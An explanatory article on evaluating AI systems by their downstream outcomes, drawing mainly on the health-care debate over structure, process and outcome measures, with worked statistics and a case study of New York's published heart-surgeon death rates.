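# Measuring deployed AI by downstream outcomes instead of output quality

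## Measuring structure, process and outcome

People who evaluate an AI system usually measure its output quality by checking its answers against a key or asking an expert or another model to grade them. They can also measure its downstream outcomes, which are the changes in people's lives or work that follow from using it. Good output does not guarantee good outcomes. Suppose a woman comes home from a long flight with a swollen calf and asks a chatbot about it. The answer covers the likely causes, including a blood clot, and plainly advises her to see a doctor that day. A physician who reads the transcript grades the answer excellent, but the woman stopped reading at "muscle strain" and went to bed, so she is no better off for having asked.

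Health care faced this problem long before chatbots existed. Hospitals, insurers and governments have argued for decades over whether to judge doctors by what they do for patients or by how the patients fare. That debate has produced a good deal of data and a usable vocabulary.

### Donabedian's scheme

Most of the vocabulary comes from Avedis Donabedian, a physician and researcher at the University of Michigan, who in 1966 reviewed the methods for judging medical care. His review, *Evaluating the Quality of Medical Care* (reprinted as Donabedian, 2005), distinguished three things an assessor can look at. Structure is the setting of care, including equipment, staff and their qualifications, and how the institution runs. Process is what doctors and nurses do, such as the tests they order and the treatment they choose. Outcome is what happens to the patient afterward, above all recovery, restored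 function and survival.

*On the correlation between outcome indicators and the structure and process indicators* (Salampessy, Portrait and colleagues, 2021) uses infection after surgery to illustrate structure, process and outcome measures. Whether a hospital has a written protocol for giving antibiotics to surgical patients is a structure measure. The share of patients who received the antibiotics as the protocol prescribes is a process measure, and the share whose wounds became infected is an outcome measure.

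Donabedian described structure, process and outcome as a chain in which each event is the end of the one before it and a means to the next. For example, a protocol exists so that patients get a drug, the drug prevents infection, and a patient without an infection goes home sooner. Each link needs its own evidence, and the further a measure is from what matters, the weaker the inference from one to the other. Structure is easy to observe but tends to support the weakest inference. Donabedian cited a study of New York City hospitals in which accreditation by itself had no apparent relation to the quality of care.

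He called outcomes "the ultimate validators of the effectiveness and quality of medical care", but wrote more about their limits than their merits. An outcome depends on what medicine can do as well as on whether the doctor did it, and on much besides medical care. Some outcomes take decades to appear. Survival is the wrong measure for a condition that cripples without killing, and even a seemingly clear success can depend on who the patient is. Fixing a dislocated hip in one position counted as good medicine for white patients, but it could disable a Navajo patient who spent much of the day sitting on the floor or in the saddle. A bad outcome also doesn't show where the care went wrong.

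### Nightingale and Codman

People argued for measuring outcomes long before Donabedian. In 1863 the nursing reformer Florence Nightingale published a table that gave 24 London hospitals a death rate of 90.84 percent. *100 Apples Divided by 15 Red Herrings* (Iezzoni, 1996) traced the figure to the statistician William Farr, who had divided the hospitals' deaths for all of 1861 by their number of patients on one day, 8 April. Dividing by the number of patients treated that year gives about 10 percent. John Bristowe, a London physician, mocked the method by applying it to recoveries, which gave recovery rates of around 900 percent.

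Critics also objected that many provincial hospitals turned away the dying and patients with tuberculosis or fever, while the city hospitals took everyone. Nightingale herself complained that some hospitals discharged hopeless patients, whose deaths soon afterward were counted against other hospitals. Iezzoni found all of these complaints repeated in the American disputes over hospital report cards in the 1980s and 1990s.

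Ernest Codman, a Boston surgeon, proposed the "end result idea", that a hospital should follow each patient long enough to learn whether the treatment had worked and, if it had not, ask why. In 1911 he opened his own small hospital to show that this was feasible, keeping a card for every patient and recording the result each year. Donabedian (1989), in *The End Results of Health Care*, pointed out that Codman used bad outcomes to examine the process. Whenever a result fell short, he also recorded a cause, which might be lack of skill, poor judgment, missing equipment or the patient's "unconquerable disease". Spiegelhalter (1999), in *Surgical audit*, contrasted this "clinical" approach with Nightingale's "epidemiological" one, and people who want to track outcomes still have to choose between the two or use both.

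### The dispute over process and outcome

In 1974 a committee of the US Institute of Medicine declared that quality "should be measured by results". One member, Mildred Morehead, dissented in an appendix, arguing that the emphasis on outcomes would damage efforts to improve practice. *Measuring the Quality of Medical Care* (McAuliffe, 1979) reviews the arguments on both sides.

Measuring outcomes is attractive because patients go to a doctor to get better. It avoids disputes over whose methods are best, and it captures the effects of things that no checklist records. *Process versus outcome indicators in the assessment of quality of health care* (Mant, 2001) gives technical expertise and operator skill as examples.

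McAuliffe replied that the quality of care is distinct from its goal. Excellent treatment can fail in most cases of a grave disease, and patients often recover despite poor treatment. He cited a study that found higher crude death rates in teaching hospitals, accredited hospitals and hospitals with better technology than in other hospitals, though hardly anyone believed that these hospitals gave worse care. In a Stanford study of surgery, patients' condition accounted for between 2 and 44 percent of the variation in outcomes, depending on the diagnosis, while all the recorded characteristics of surgeons and hospitals together accounted for at most 1 percent. The 1 percent figure is weaker evidence against outcome measures than McAuliffe suggested, because the characteristics were things like size, spending and specialist certification. If those are poor guides to quality, one would expect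 them to have only a weak link with outcomes. His evidence that different outcome measures often disagreed with one another is harder to dismiss. In one study, ratings based on patients' symptoms and ratings based on their level of activity correlated at only 0.19, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

One advantage of process measures is that the provider directly controls what they track. A hospital can't tell what to change from a high death rate alone, but it can if it learns that it gave antibiotics to too few surgical patients. Process data also arrive sooner than outcome data. Most publicly reported health care quality measures are process measures, according to *Types of Health Care Quality Measures*, a guide from AHRQ, the US government's health care research agency.

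Good scores on process measures may not mean good results. A checklist records whether a doctor performed a procedure, not how well, and the editorial *Assessing the quality of care* warned that such measures are useful only where research supports the procedure. Even where it does, scores may not track outcomes. Salampessy and colleagues compared the published indicators of Dutch hospitals from 2011 to 2018 for breast cancer, colorectal cancer and hip replacement. Of 204 tests for a link between a structure or process indicator and an outcome indicator, 27 were statistically significant, and only about 16 of those pointed in the expected direction. A procedure can work even when hospital scores show no such link. For example, experiments on individual patients had already established that antibiotics prevent infection. But a hospital with many infections may respond by becoming strict about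 antibiotics, and then it will score well on process and badly on outcome in the same year. The Dutch result still undermines the use of process scores to tell patients which hospital will give them the better outcome.

McAuliffe was more hopeful, based on data on individual patients. The health researcher Robert Brook had found a weak correlation, 0.30, between the adequacy of care and its results. McAuliffe looked at the percentages behind that correlation and found that 89.9 percent of patients had a satisfactory outcome where reviewers judged the care adequate, against 55.1 percent where they judged it inadequate. The gap is substantial, though differences in how sick the patients were may explain part of it, since nobody had corrected for them.

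He concluded that neither kind of measure was clearly superior. In *Commentary on Some Studies of the Quality of Care*, Donabedian (1987) made the stronger claim that an assessor can use either one to judge quality, but only if what doctors do causes the result. The choice between them then depends on cost, timing and purpose. Mant thought outcomes were worth measuring only where differences in care are likely to produce sizable differences in health, and where the outcome is common enough for those differences to be detected.

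### Why outcomes differ

Mant listed four reasons why two hospitals might report different death rates, and *Benchmarking Strategies for Measuring the Quality of Healthcare* (Lovaglio, 2012) discusses them at length.

- **Case mix.** One hospital may treat sicker patients. When the US government first published hospital death rates in 1986, the institutions with alarming figures included a hospice, as Normand and Shahian (2007), in *Statistical and Clinical Aspects of Hospital Outcomes Profiling*, recount. Statisticians try to correct for such differences by risk adjustment, which estimates how many deaths to expect from the patients a hospital actually had.
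- **Data collection.** The hospitals may count differently. In Nightingale's day most of them included people who were dead on arrival, while some left out anyone who died within 24 hours.
- **Chance.** A few deaths more or less can move a small hospital's rate a long way, and can equally well hide a real difference.
- **Quality of care.** One hospital may simply be better.

Lovaglio calls quality a diagnosis by exclusion, because an analyst may suspect it only after ruling out the other causes of a difference in outcomes. Those other causes can account for most of the difference. In a Dutch comparison of stroke centers, *Improving quality of stroke care through benchmarking center performance*, case mix had a much larger effect on the differences in outcome than structure and process did.

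Measuring the effect of a treatment or tool means comparing what happened to the people who received it with what would have happened to the same people without it. Nobody can observe this second outcome, called the counterfactual, because the woman with the swollen calf either asked the chatbot or did not. The best substitute is a randomized trial, in which chance decides who gets the tool. The groups then differ at the start only by luck, so a later difference beyond what luck would produce is due to the tool. Doctors refuse to conclude from uncontrolled results that a drug works, because too much else affects the patients. McAuliffe points out that an auditor who judges care good or bad from uncontrolled results is making the same inference, with no better justification.

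Researchers often report such comparisons as an odds ratio. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. In Brook's data, 62 of the 69 patients with adequate care did well and 7 did not, so their odds of doing well were about 8.9 to 1. Among patients with inadequate care, 125 did well and 102 did not, so their odds were about 1.2 to 1. Dividing the first odds by the second gives an odds ratio of about 7.2, where 1 would mean no difference. Patients with adequate care were only about 1.6 times as likely to do well, at 90 percent compared with 55 percent. The odds ratio is much larger than this ratio of percentages because doing well was common. An adjusted odds ratio corrects for other differences between the groups, such as age or severity of illness.

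A confidence interval shows how uncertain chance makes such a figure. The usual 95 percent interval for the 7.2 runs from roughly 3.2 to 16.5. The 95 percent means that if researchers repeated the study many times and computed an interval each time, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true value. When the interval for an odds ratio includes 1, the data are compatible with no difference. The interval accounts only for chance, so if healthier patients got better care in Brook's study, the whole interval is shifted away from the true value.

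Because the outcomes that matter can be rare or take a long time to appear, researchers often use a surrogate outcome, which is an earlier or easier measurement, instead. For example, Dutch hospitals report how often a cancer operation leaves tumor cells at the edge of the removed tissue. They know this soon after surgery, but patients care about whether the cancer comes back. The surrogate is useful because other research has linked it to recurrence, and its usefulness depends on how strong that evidence is.

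### Carrying the scheme over to AI

Donabedian's categories have already left the hospital once. *Conceptual Framework for a New Tool for Evaluating the Quality of Diabetes* Consumer-Information Web Sites (2003) drew on them to judge health information online. For AI systems the nearest equivalents look like this:

| Level | In a hospital | For an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | Equipment, staff qualifications, a written protocol | Score on a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks |
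| Process | Share of patients who got the recommended drug | Grades for real conversations with users |
| Outcome | Infection, recovery, death | Effects on users, such as an illness treated in time or an exam passed without help |

Output quality covers the first two rows, and downstream outcomes are the third. The analogy is inexact in several places.

In a benchmark, the system performs a task on test material, not for someone who needs the answer. Donabedian's remarks on sampling therefore fit benchmarks better than his definition of structure does. He separated the capacity to give good care from the care that patients actually receive, and suggested that assessors might test capacity with hypothetical cases. A benchmark score is much like a doctor's exam result, because both measure capacity. Tests that simulate a whole conversation with a patient fall somewhere between the first row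 and the second.

Grading real conversations is closer to a medical audit. It is easier in one respect, because a transcript contains everything the chatbot wrote, whereas auditors of medical records can't be sure whether they are rating the care or the note-taking. But both depend on graders, who can differ in how strictly they mark. In one hospital study that Donabedian reviewed, one of two assessors regularly gave the same cases lower marks, although both would have ranked the hospitals in the same order. This is some reason to trust one set of graders' ranking of AI systems more than their marks.

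The larger gap is in the evidence that a good grade leads to a good outcome. The best medical process measures rest on trials showing that the drug or procedure helps, whereas a grader who marks a chatbot's answer as complete, accurate and kind is usually relying on judgment, without a trial showing that people who receive such answers do better. The outcome also depends more on the user, because a surgical team gives the antibiotic itself, while a chatbot supplies text that somebody has to read, believe and act on. Medicine has a milder version of this problem when patients do not take their pills, which McAuliffe counted among the reasons outcomes are an impure measure of care.

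Hospital staff know who their patients are and roughly what they came for. A general-purpose assistant, by contrast, may help one person with a rash and the next with a tax form or a broken program, so no single outcome is comparable to health in medicine. Many users also consult other people and tools, which makes it hard to determine how much of any result to credit to the assistant.

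## Why death rates can miss poor heart attack care

Death rates can fail to separate a good hospital from a bad one even when both treat identical patients and count deaths the same way. Mant and Hicks (1995), in *Detecting differences in quality of care*, showed this with a calculation about heart attacks. The Scottish Office had recently published death rates for Scottish hospitals, based on three years of patients, and Mant and Hicks wanted to know how large a lapse in care had to be to show up in such figures.

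### Two fictional hospitals

They began with four treatments that trials had shown to save lives after a heart attack: aspirin; thrombolysis, which uses drugs to dissolve the clot blocking the artery; beta blockers, which reduce the heart's workload; and ACE inhibitors, which relax the blood vessels. One of these drugs alone may change the death rate very little. In *ISIS 4*, a trial of an ACE inhibitor with about 58,000 patients, 7.19 percent of those assigned the drug died within five weeks, compared with 7.69 percent of those assigned a placebo.

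Mant and Hicks took the proportional reduction in deaths that trials had found for each of the four treatments, scaled it down to allow for patients who could not have the treatment, and added the results. They assumed a death rate of 30 percent without any treatment, which was the worst 30-day figure in the Scottish data. Full use of all four treatments would then lower the rate by 16.35 percentage points, to about 14 percent, and save one life for every six patients admitted. A typical district hospital with 450 heart attack admissions a year would save 74 of those patients.

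These assumptions are generous, as Mant and Hicks acknowledged. Research had confirmed that the effects of aspirin and thrombolysis add up, but not that the other two drugs add their full effect. In the trials of aspirin and thrombolysis, only 11 percent of untreated patients died, and from that rate Mant and Hicks estimated a total reduction of 5.1 percentage points. The generous assumptions favor death rates as a measure, because a larger effect on deaths is easier to detect.

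Mant and Hicks then imagined two hospitals, A and B, with the same kinds of patients, the same ambulance service, and the same tests and definitions for a heart attack. Hospital A uses none of the four treatments, and 30 percent of its patients die. Hospital B uses them to some extent, and its death rate is lower in proportion. Mant and Hicks calculated how much data each hospital would have to collect to be likely to show the difference in deaths, and how much to show the difference in treatment. The number of lives and two of the treatment rates in the table follow from their assumptions by simple arithmetic.

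| Death rate at B (30% at A) | Use of the treatments at B (none at A) | Extra lives B saves per year | Data needed if they compare deaths | Data needed if they compare treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29% | about 6% | 4 or 5 | 73 years | 4 months |
| 25% | 31% | 22 | 3 years | 27 patients per hospital, about 3 weeks |
| 21% | about 56% | 40 | 1 year | 12 patients per hospital, under 2 weeks |

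### The sample-size formula

The arithmetic behind such figures is short. Gan (2025), in *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research*, gives the standard formula for the number of patients each group needs:

n per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p1 − p2)²

Here p1 and p2 are the true proportions of patients who die, or who get a treatment, in two hospitals with n patients each. The standard error, which is the typical chance error in the measured difference between the two proportions, is the square root of [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / n. Each p(1 − p) term reflects how much a hospital's proportion varies by chance, and it is largest when p is 50 percent.

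By convention, a difference is statistically significant when it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. Two equally good hospitals would differ by that much only 5 percent of the time. But if the true gap were exactly 1.96 standard errors, a study would find a significant difference only about half the time, because the observed gap falls below the true one as often as above it. If the true gap were 0.84 standard errors larger, that chance would rise to 80 percent, which statisticians call 80 percent power. Setting the true gap equal to 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors and solving for n gives the formula.

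The first comparison is the small difference in deaths, 30 percent against 29 percent. The sum in the square brackets is 0.30 × 0.70 + 0.29 × 0.71 = 0.4159, and the squared gap is 0.01² = 0.0001. So n = 7.84 × 0.4159 / 0.0001, or about 32,600 patients per hospital. A hospital with 450 patients a year would need 73 years to reach that number, as in the table.

For treatment rates, the formula works only if each group can expect at least five treated and five untreated patients, so it can't be used for a hospital that treats nobody. Suppose instead that one hospital treats 30 percent of its patients and the other treats 60 percent. The sum in brackets is 0.21 + 0.24 = 0.45 and the squared gap is 0.09, so n = 7.84 × 5, or about 40 patients per hospital. Both hospitals would have that many within five weeks.

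On Mant and Hicks's assumptions, these same two hospitals would have death rates of 25.2 and 20.4 percent. Detecting that difference would take about 1,200 patients at each hospital, or two years and eight months. The gap in deaths is about a sixth of the gap in treatment, and the number of patients needed is inversely proportional to the square of the gap, so detecting the gap in deaths takes about thirty times as many patients. If the treatments lowered the death rate by only 5.1 points, from 11 to 5.9 percent, the wait would be nearly 12 years.

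Comparing one hospital with a national average, which chance hardly affects, roughly halves these numbers. But half of 73 years is still too long to be useful to anyone who runs a hospital. Data accumulate much faster across a whole country, since 73 hospitals of this size admit 32,600 heart attack patients in a single year. A country can therefore tell from deaths whether its health service is improving long before it can tell which hospitals lag behind.

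The same arithmetic applies to AI tools. If a chatbot cut some serious harm from 10 in 1,000 users to 9 in 1,000, a trial would need about 148,000 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the drop. A popular chatbot has that many users, but researchers would have to find out what happened to them. Clinics have far fewer patients, and the trial of an AI assistant in Kenya, described in a later section, had this problem.

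### The case for judging by process

In *Use of process measures to monitor the quality of clinical practice* (2007), Lilford, Brown and Nicholl called outcomes "a blunt instrument for judging performance" and wanted process measures to replace them. They objected most to regulators and funders using outcomes to punish or reward, for instance by suspending a doctor or cutting a hospital's income.

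Their main reason was that too many things besides the quality of care affect outcomes. They also denied that risk adjustment can solve the problem, a claim tested by New York's experience with heart surgeons. Pitches, Mohammed and Lilford (2007), in *What is the empirical evidence that hospitals with higher-risk adjusted mortality rates*, describe a simulation of how well death rates detect poor care. In the simulation, one hospital in ten gave poor care, and a quarter of the deaths in those hospitals were preventable, compared with 5 percent elsewhere. High death rates identified only 35 percent of the poor hospitals, and nearly half of the hospitals with high rates were giving acceptable care. For pneumonia deaths alone, the detection rate fell to 10 percent.

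Lilford and colleagues also worried about how staff respond to a high death rate, which shames them without showing them what to change. Staff may then dispute the figures, classify patients as sicker than they are, or concentrate on patients who would do well anyway.

Process measures show staff what to fix, and they can also partly correct for differences in case mix. Sicker patients need more care, so staff have more chances to make a mistake. An auditor can adjust for this by counting errors per opportunity instead of per patient.

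Lilford and colleagues also argued that process measures give every hospital something to improve. In 20 British maternity units, they had found that compliance with one evidence-based standard did not correlate with compliance with another, so a unit with good overall results could still be neglecting something important. They calculated that raising quality by 10 percent everywhere would produce a health gain of 10 percent, while bringing up the worst tenth of hospitals would produce a gain of 7.2 percent, even if regulators identified those hospitals perfectly. The comparison depends on a general improvement of 10 percent being achievable, and they offered no evidence that this is as easy as improving the worst performers.

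Although they proposed replacing outcome measures, they would keep them for research, for publication with a warning attached, and as an alarm when a hospital's figures change abruptly or lie at least three standard deviations from the norm. For example, investigating an outbreak of infection might reveal a contaminated water supply that no checklist covers. They also admitted that process measures cost more, because clinically trained staff have to read case notes, and that hospitals may neglect whatever the auditors don't check.

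That last problem also applies to the fictional hospitals. An audit of four drugs can't detect a slow cardiac arrest team or nurses who miss the signs of a complication. Mant and Hicks conceded that if such things have a large effect on survival, death rates become relatively more useful. There is some evidence that heart attack death rates are informative. In a study with 17 years of follow-up, patients treated at hospitals with good 30-day death rates also lived longer on average, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Quality in 30 day post MI mortality linked to increased life expectancy*. An average over many hospitals can show this even if any one hospital's rate is unreliable.

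### Do hospitals with better process have fewer deaths?

A process measure is valid only if evidence links the process to the outcome, and large trials provided that evidence for the four heart attack treatments. Even so, researchers have only sometimes found that hospitals with better process scores have lower death rates.

Pitches and colleagues collected 36 studies containing 51 comparisons between quality of care and risk-adjusted death rates. Better care was associated with higher mortality in 9 comparisons, had no correlation with mortality in 16, and was associated with lower mortality in 26. Three of those 26 results depended on a single unusual hospital. Heart attack studies were no more consistent than the rest. In one, hospitals with low mortality prescribed more aspirin and beta blockers than those with high mortality, but gave less thrombolysis. In another, process measures explained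 only 6 percent of the variation in heart attack deaths between hospitals.

In *Hospital quality measures* (2017), Ngantcha, Le-Pogam and colleagues compared five process indicators from French hospitals in 2009 with deaths within 30, 60 and 90 days of admission. They divided each hospital's deaths by the number predicted from its patients' risk. They also corrected for imprecision in the process scores, which were based on only 60 to 80 patient records per hospital. Four of the 15 associations were statistically significant.

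Three of those four associations involved the same indicator, the share of patients whose weight the staff had recorded within two days of admission. The model predicted that a hospital that did this for every patient would have a 29 percent lower death ratio at 30 days than one that did it for none, and about half the ratio at 60 and 90 days. Weighing patients helps staff notice malnutrition, but it is unlikely to halve mortality. A more likely explanation is that hospitals that weigh their patients are careful in other ways too. The fourth association, between complete anesthetic records and deaths within 30 days, barely reached statistical significance.

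The indicator with by far the best causal support showed no significant link to death rates. It recorded whether heart attack patients left the hospital with prescriptions for four recommended drugs, including a beta blocker and an ACE inhibitor. The estimate for 30-day deaths linked better performance on the indicator to more deaths, with a ratio of 3.9, but its 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.83 to 18.3, so the data were compatible with anything from a modest benefit to a large harm. At least a quarter of the 304 hospitals had no deaths in this group within 30 days. With so few deaths, a null result is weak evidence against the indicator.

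Chance is a less convincing explanation for the Dutch results described earlier, in which only 27 of 204 tests showed a significant link. Salampessy and colleagues also averaged each hospital's scores over several years, which removes some of the random variation, and the share of significant links rose to 10 out of 38. They saw no systematic pattern in these links, but 8 of the 10 were in the expected direction, which is consistent with noise hiding a weak but real relationship. However, the indicators with the strongest scientific support did no better than the others in the yearly comparisons, with 12 significant links out of 106, half of them in the wrong direction. And when a hospital's process scores changed over time, its outcomes seldom changed with them.

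Some American studies suggest that process indicators are related to mortality, but only weakly. In one, 31 of 39 associations between the two were significant, yet the indicators predicted only small differences in deaths. Comparisons between hospitals can show a weaker effect than trials do because a trial changes one treatment and holds the rest of the patient's care constant. Two hospitals differ in many ways, so the treatment may account for little of the difference in their death rates.

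A weak correlation also doesn't show which of the two measures is at fault. Salampessy and colleagues assumed that the outcome indicators were closer to the truth, but acknowledged that they could not rule out the opposite. A low process score is a poor basis for predicting how many patients will die, but when good trials support the treatment, it is reason enough to act, because some patients are going without something that would help them.

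Studies of individual patients can make the link between quality of care and survival look stronger than it is. *Association between quality of care indicators and clinical outcomes*, a Swedish study of heart valve replacement, found that 16 of 20 quality indicators were associated with better survival after a year. But three of the strongest indicators were the absence of a blocked coronary artery, a stroke or new dialysis after the procedure. These are themselves outcomes, and patients who avoid a stroke can be expected to live longer.

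### Chance and case mix in process measures

Process measures also contain some noise. *Variation and statistical reliability of publicly reported primary care diagnostic activity indicators* (Abel, Saunders and colleagues, 2017) examined 16 indicators of how well nearly 8,000 English general practices detect cancer. The process indicators included screening coverage and the rate of urgent referrals. The outcome indicators covered how cancers were found, such as the share that doctors discovered only after an emergency admission. None of the 16 measured survival or recovery, so the study is only indirect evidence about death rates.

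| Share of the variation between practices | Process indicators | Outcome indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Due to chance | 7–45% | 65–85% |
| Due to patients' age and sex, after removing chance | 20–75% | 5–31% |
| Due to both together | 48–79% | 76–88% |

In *Unpacking quality indicators*, an editorial on the study, Tinmouth concluded that chance and case mix affect process measures "to a lesser extent than outcome measures". That is right for chance alone and for chance and case mix combined. But age and sex alone affect process measures more than outcome measures, because a practice with many older patients will refer more people for cancer tests.

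The outcome indicators were so unreliable mostly because the number of cases was small. The median practice had six cancers a year that were discovered through an emergency, and chance accounted for 83 percent of the variation in that indicator. Distinguishing nine in ten practices with adequate reliability would take more than 24 years of data. Urgent referral for suspected lung cancer was the only process indicator that also fell short, and the median practice made only five such referrals a year. A process measure of something rare therefore has much the same weakness as a death rate.

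Even a reliable indicator may be a poor measure of quality. Abel and colleagues point out that some of these indicators may reliably separate practices with many older patients from practices with few, regardless of the care doctors provide. According to Tinmouth, researchers had linked only a few of the process indicators to outcomes such as survival.

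## New York's published death rates for heart surgeons

New York State has published death rates for bypass surgery since 1990, first by hospital and soon afterward by surgeon. In this operation, a surgeon uses a blood vessel from elsewhere in the patient's body to carry blood around a blocked heart artery. Death rates are a better measure of this surgery than of most medical care, because patients who die of the operation usually die soon afterward and the surgeon's skill plausibly makes a large difference. Several teams of researchers have evaluated the program and reached opposite conclusions.

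### How the rates became public

The state's health commissioner had noticed that death and complication rates after heart surgery varied widely between hospitals, according to a history by the hospital group Mount Sinai. Some hospitals might have had sicker patients, so the health department began collecting data on each patient's condition. In 1990 it gave the *New York Times* adjusted results that identified the hospitals only by number, but the names came out the next day.

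The newspaper *Newsday* then sued for the figures on individual surgeons. *M.D.'s Describe Concerns About Public Release of Outcome Statistics* (Chassin, Hannan and DeBuono, 1996) gives the department's reasons for resisting the lawsuit. Most surgeons do too few operations in a year to have a stable death rate, and readers could easily misinterpret the numbers. The department lost, and *Newsday* published the surgeons' rates in December 1991. Physicians were so angry that the state's Cardiac Advisory Committee voted to recommend that hospitals submit their data in a form that hid the surgeon's identity.

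In 1992 the department and the committee agreed on a compromise in which the department would combine three years of data and name only surgeons who had performed at least 200 operations at one hospital in that time. Chassin and colleagues complained that the first press reports had ranked hospitals on differences of a few tenths of a percentage point, which had no statistical or clinical meaning.

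### How the state calculates a rate

The New York State Department of Health's *Adult Cardiac Surgery in New York State 2013-2015* (2018) explains the method. Hospitals report about 40 traits of each patient, such as age, kidney function and how well the heart pumps. The department then takes four steps:

1. It fits a logistic regression to the data on all bypass patients in the state. This is a formula that predicts a patient's probability of dying from the traits that turn out to matter.
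2. It applies the formula to each patient, which gives a predicted risk.
3. It adds up the predicted risks of one surgeon's patients. The sum is the expected number of deaths, E, which is how many of these patients would have died if the surgeon had performed like the state as a whole.
4. It divides the observed number of deaths, O, by E and multiplies the result by the statewide death rate.

adjusted rate = (O / E) × statewide rate

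In the regression, each trait multiplies the odds of dying by a fixed factor. For patients in 2015, the factor was 1.07 for every year of age above 60, 1.9 for diabetes, 2.7 for diseased arteries outside the heart and 3.1 for kidney failure that required dialysis. A 60-year-old of ordinary build with none of the listed risk factors had a predicted risk of about 0.2 percent. A 70-year-old with diabetes and diseased arteries outside the heart had a risk of about 1.8 percent, and dialysis would have raised it to 5.4 percent. The model separates patients fairly well. In a random pair of one patient who died and one who survived, the one who died had the higher predicted risk 83 percent of the time.

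As a hypothetical example of the adjustment, suppose the statewide death rate is 2.5 percent and two surgeons have each operated on 200 patients.

| | Surgeon A | Surgeon B |
|---|---|---|
| Observed deaths (O) | 6 | 4 |
| Crude death rate | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Expected deaths (E) | 8 | 3 |
| O / E | 0.75 | 1.33 |
| Adjusted death rate | 1.9% | 3.3% |

A has the lower adjusted death rate, even though B's crude rate is lower. A's patients had an average predicted risk of 4 percent, compared with 1.5 percent for B's. A lost fewer patients than expected, and B lost more.

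Both adjusted rates are very imprecise. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.7 to 4.1 percent for A and from about 0.9 to 8.5 percent for B. Both intervals include the state rate of 2.5 percent, so neither surgeon differs significantly from the average. B would have been exactly average with one fewer death. Even if B were an average surgeon with three expected deaths, chance alone would produce four or more deaths about 35 percent of the time.

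The real figures are just as uncertain. From 2013 to 2015, one New York surgeon performed 202 bypass operations without a death, but the confidence interval for the surgeon's death rate still reached 2.55 percent, well above the state rate of 1.54 percent. Of the 38 hospitals that did bypass surgery in 2015, none had a death rate significantly below the state's, and only one had a rate significantly above it.

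The department counts deaths in the hospital and deaths elsewhere within 30 days of surgery. Iezzoni, in *Getting Started and Defining Terms*, describes a program in Cleveland where counting only hospital deaths would have been misleading. Between 1991 and 1997 the adjusted death rates in Cleveland's hospitals fell, but the share of patients who died within 30 days of admission did not change significantly. More patients were dying soon after they left the hospital, which is what Nightingale had complained about in the 1860s.

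### Did the program save lives?

In *The effects of New York's bypass surgery provider profiling*, Peterson, DeLong and colleagues (1998) studied bypass patients on Medicare, the US government's insurance for people aged 65 and over. Between 1987 and 1992, the share who died within 30 days of the operation fell by 33 percent in New York and by 19 percent nationwide. By 1992 New York had the lowest risk-adjusted death rate of any state. Peterson and colleagues cautioned that the results might not hold for younger patients or for later years, according to California Healthline's *Cardiac Care*. Individual surgeons' rates were public for only the last year of the study, so most of the improvement came before they were published.

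The fall in New York's death rate may also have happened without the program. Massachusetts published no such rates, yet Ghali, Ash and colleagues, in *Statewide quality improvement initiatives and mortality after cardiac surgery*, found that the death rate after bypass surgery in its hospitals fell from 4.7 percent in 1990 to 3.3 percent in 1994. After risk adjustment the drop was 42 percent, comparable to the drop New York reported over a similar period. Hospitals in northern New England improved too. Their heart surgery teams visited one another and worked out the best practice together, which the review *Cardiac surgery report cards* describes as highly effective. New York's results are therefore weak evidence that publishing the rates helped, though collecting the data may well have.

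There is better evidence that the ratings carried real information. Ashish Jha and Arnold Epstein, health researchers at Harvard, examined data from 1989 to 2002 in *The predictive accuracy of the New York State coronary artery bypass surgery* (2006). Patients who picked a top-rated surgeon or hospital from the latest report were about half as likely to die as those who picked one from the bottom quarter. MDedge's *Bad Grades on CABG Report Card Don't Affect Hospital Market Share* gives adjusted death rates of 1.58 percent for the best tenth of surgeons and 3.20 percent for the worst tenth. Chance can't explain why past ratings predict later deaths, since luck doesn't carry over from one report to the next, but unrecorded differences between patients could. A surgeon whose patients are sicker than the data show will probably have similar patients the next year.

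Few patients seem to have used this information. Jha and Epstein found that hospitals and surgeons with good ratings did not gain a larger share of the operations. Chassin and colleagues had earlier noticed that 8.7 percent of bypass patients went to hospitals with significantly high death rates in 1989, and 9.5 percent did in 1993.

After a report came out, 20 percent of the surgeons in the bottom quarter stopped doing bypass surgery in New York, compared with 5 percent of the rest. Their departure might have protected patients, but it is unclear how many left because of their ratings. Jha and Epstein traced 25 of the 31 who had left, and 9 of them were still doing bypass operations in other states. Of the 18 who answered questions about their decision, 10 said that the report had played no part. The Commonwealth Fund's *Patients May Be Making Fatal Mistake Ignoring Bypass Ratings* (2006)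 quotes Epstein's warning that labeling the wrong surgeons as poor performers is "extraordinarily disruptive". Given the wide confidence intervals above, some of the labels must have been wrong.

### Avoiding high-risk patients

A surgeon can lower a published death rate by operating better or by turning away the patients most likely to die. Risk adjustment is supposed to remove the incentive to turn patients away, since a high-risk patient also raises the number of expected deaths. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2002), in *Is More Information Better?*, gave three reasons why it may not. Doctors know things about a patient that aren't in the database, so they can decline people who are sicker than their records suggest. A mediocre surgeon may do nearly as well as an excellent one with fairly healthy patients, and so has a reason to prefer them. And a few unlucky deaths can ruin a surgeon's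 reputation, while equally good luck helps it much less, so surgeons have a reason to avoid patients whose outcomes are hard to predict.

In a survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63 percent of heart surgeons said they had accepted only healthier candidates for bypass surgery because of published death rates, and 59 percent of cardiologists said it had become harder to find a surgeon for severely ill patients. New York later also published death rates for angioplasty, in which a cardiologist opens a blocked artery with a balloon. According to American Medical News (2005), more than 83 percent of the 120 cardiologists who answered a survey agreed that publication might keep high-risk patients from getting a procedure that could help them. O. Wayne Isom, a heart surgeon in New York City, thought such patients could be better off if doctors worried about ratings referred them to someone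 more comfortable with the risk.

Dranove and colleagues set out to measure what surgeons did. The difficulty is that patients who were turned away do not appear in any data on bypass surgery. But surgeons have no control over who has a heart attack, so the team followed all elderly Medicare patients who went to a hospital with one, whether or not they had an operation. There were about 1.77 million of them between 1987 and 1994. Pennsylvania had begun publishing death rates for hospitals and surgeons in late 1992, and the team compared New York and Pennsylvania with all the other states:

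effect of publication = (change in New York and Pennsylvania) − (change in the other states)

Economists call this design difference-in-differences. The subtraction removes the effect of anything that changed heart care across the whole country. It gives the right answer only if the two states would otherwise have followed the same trend as the other states.

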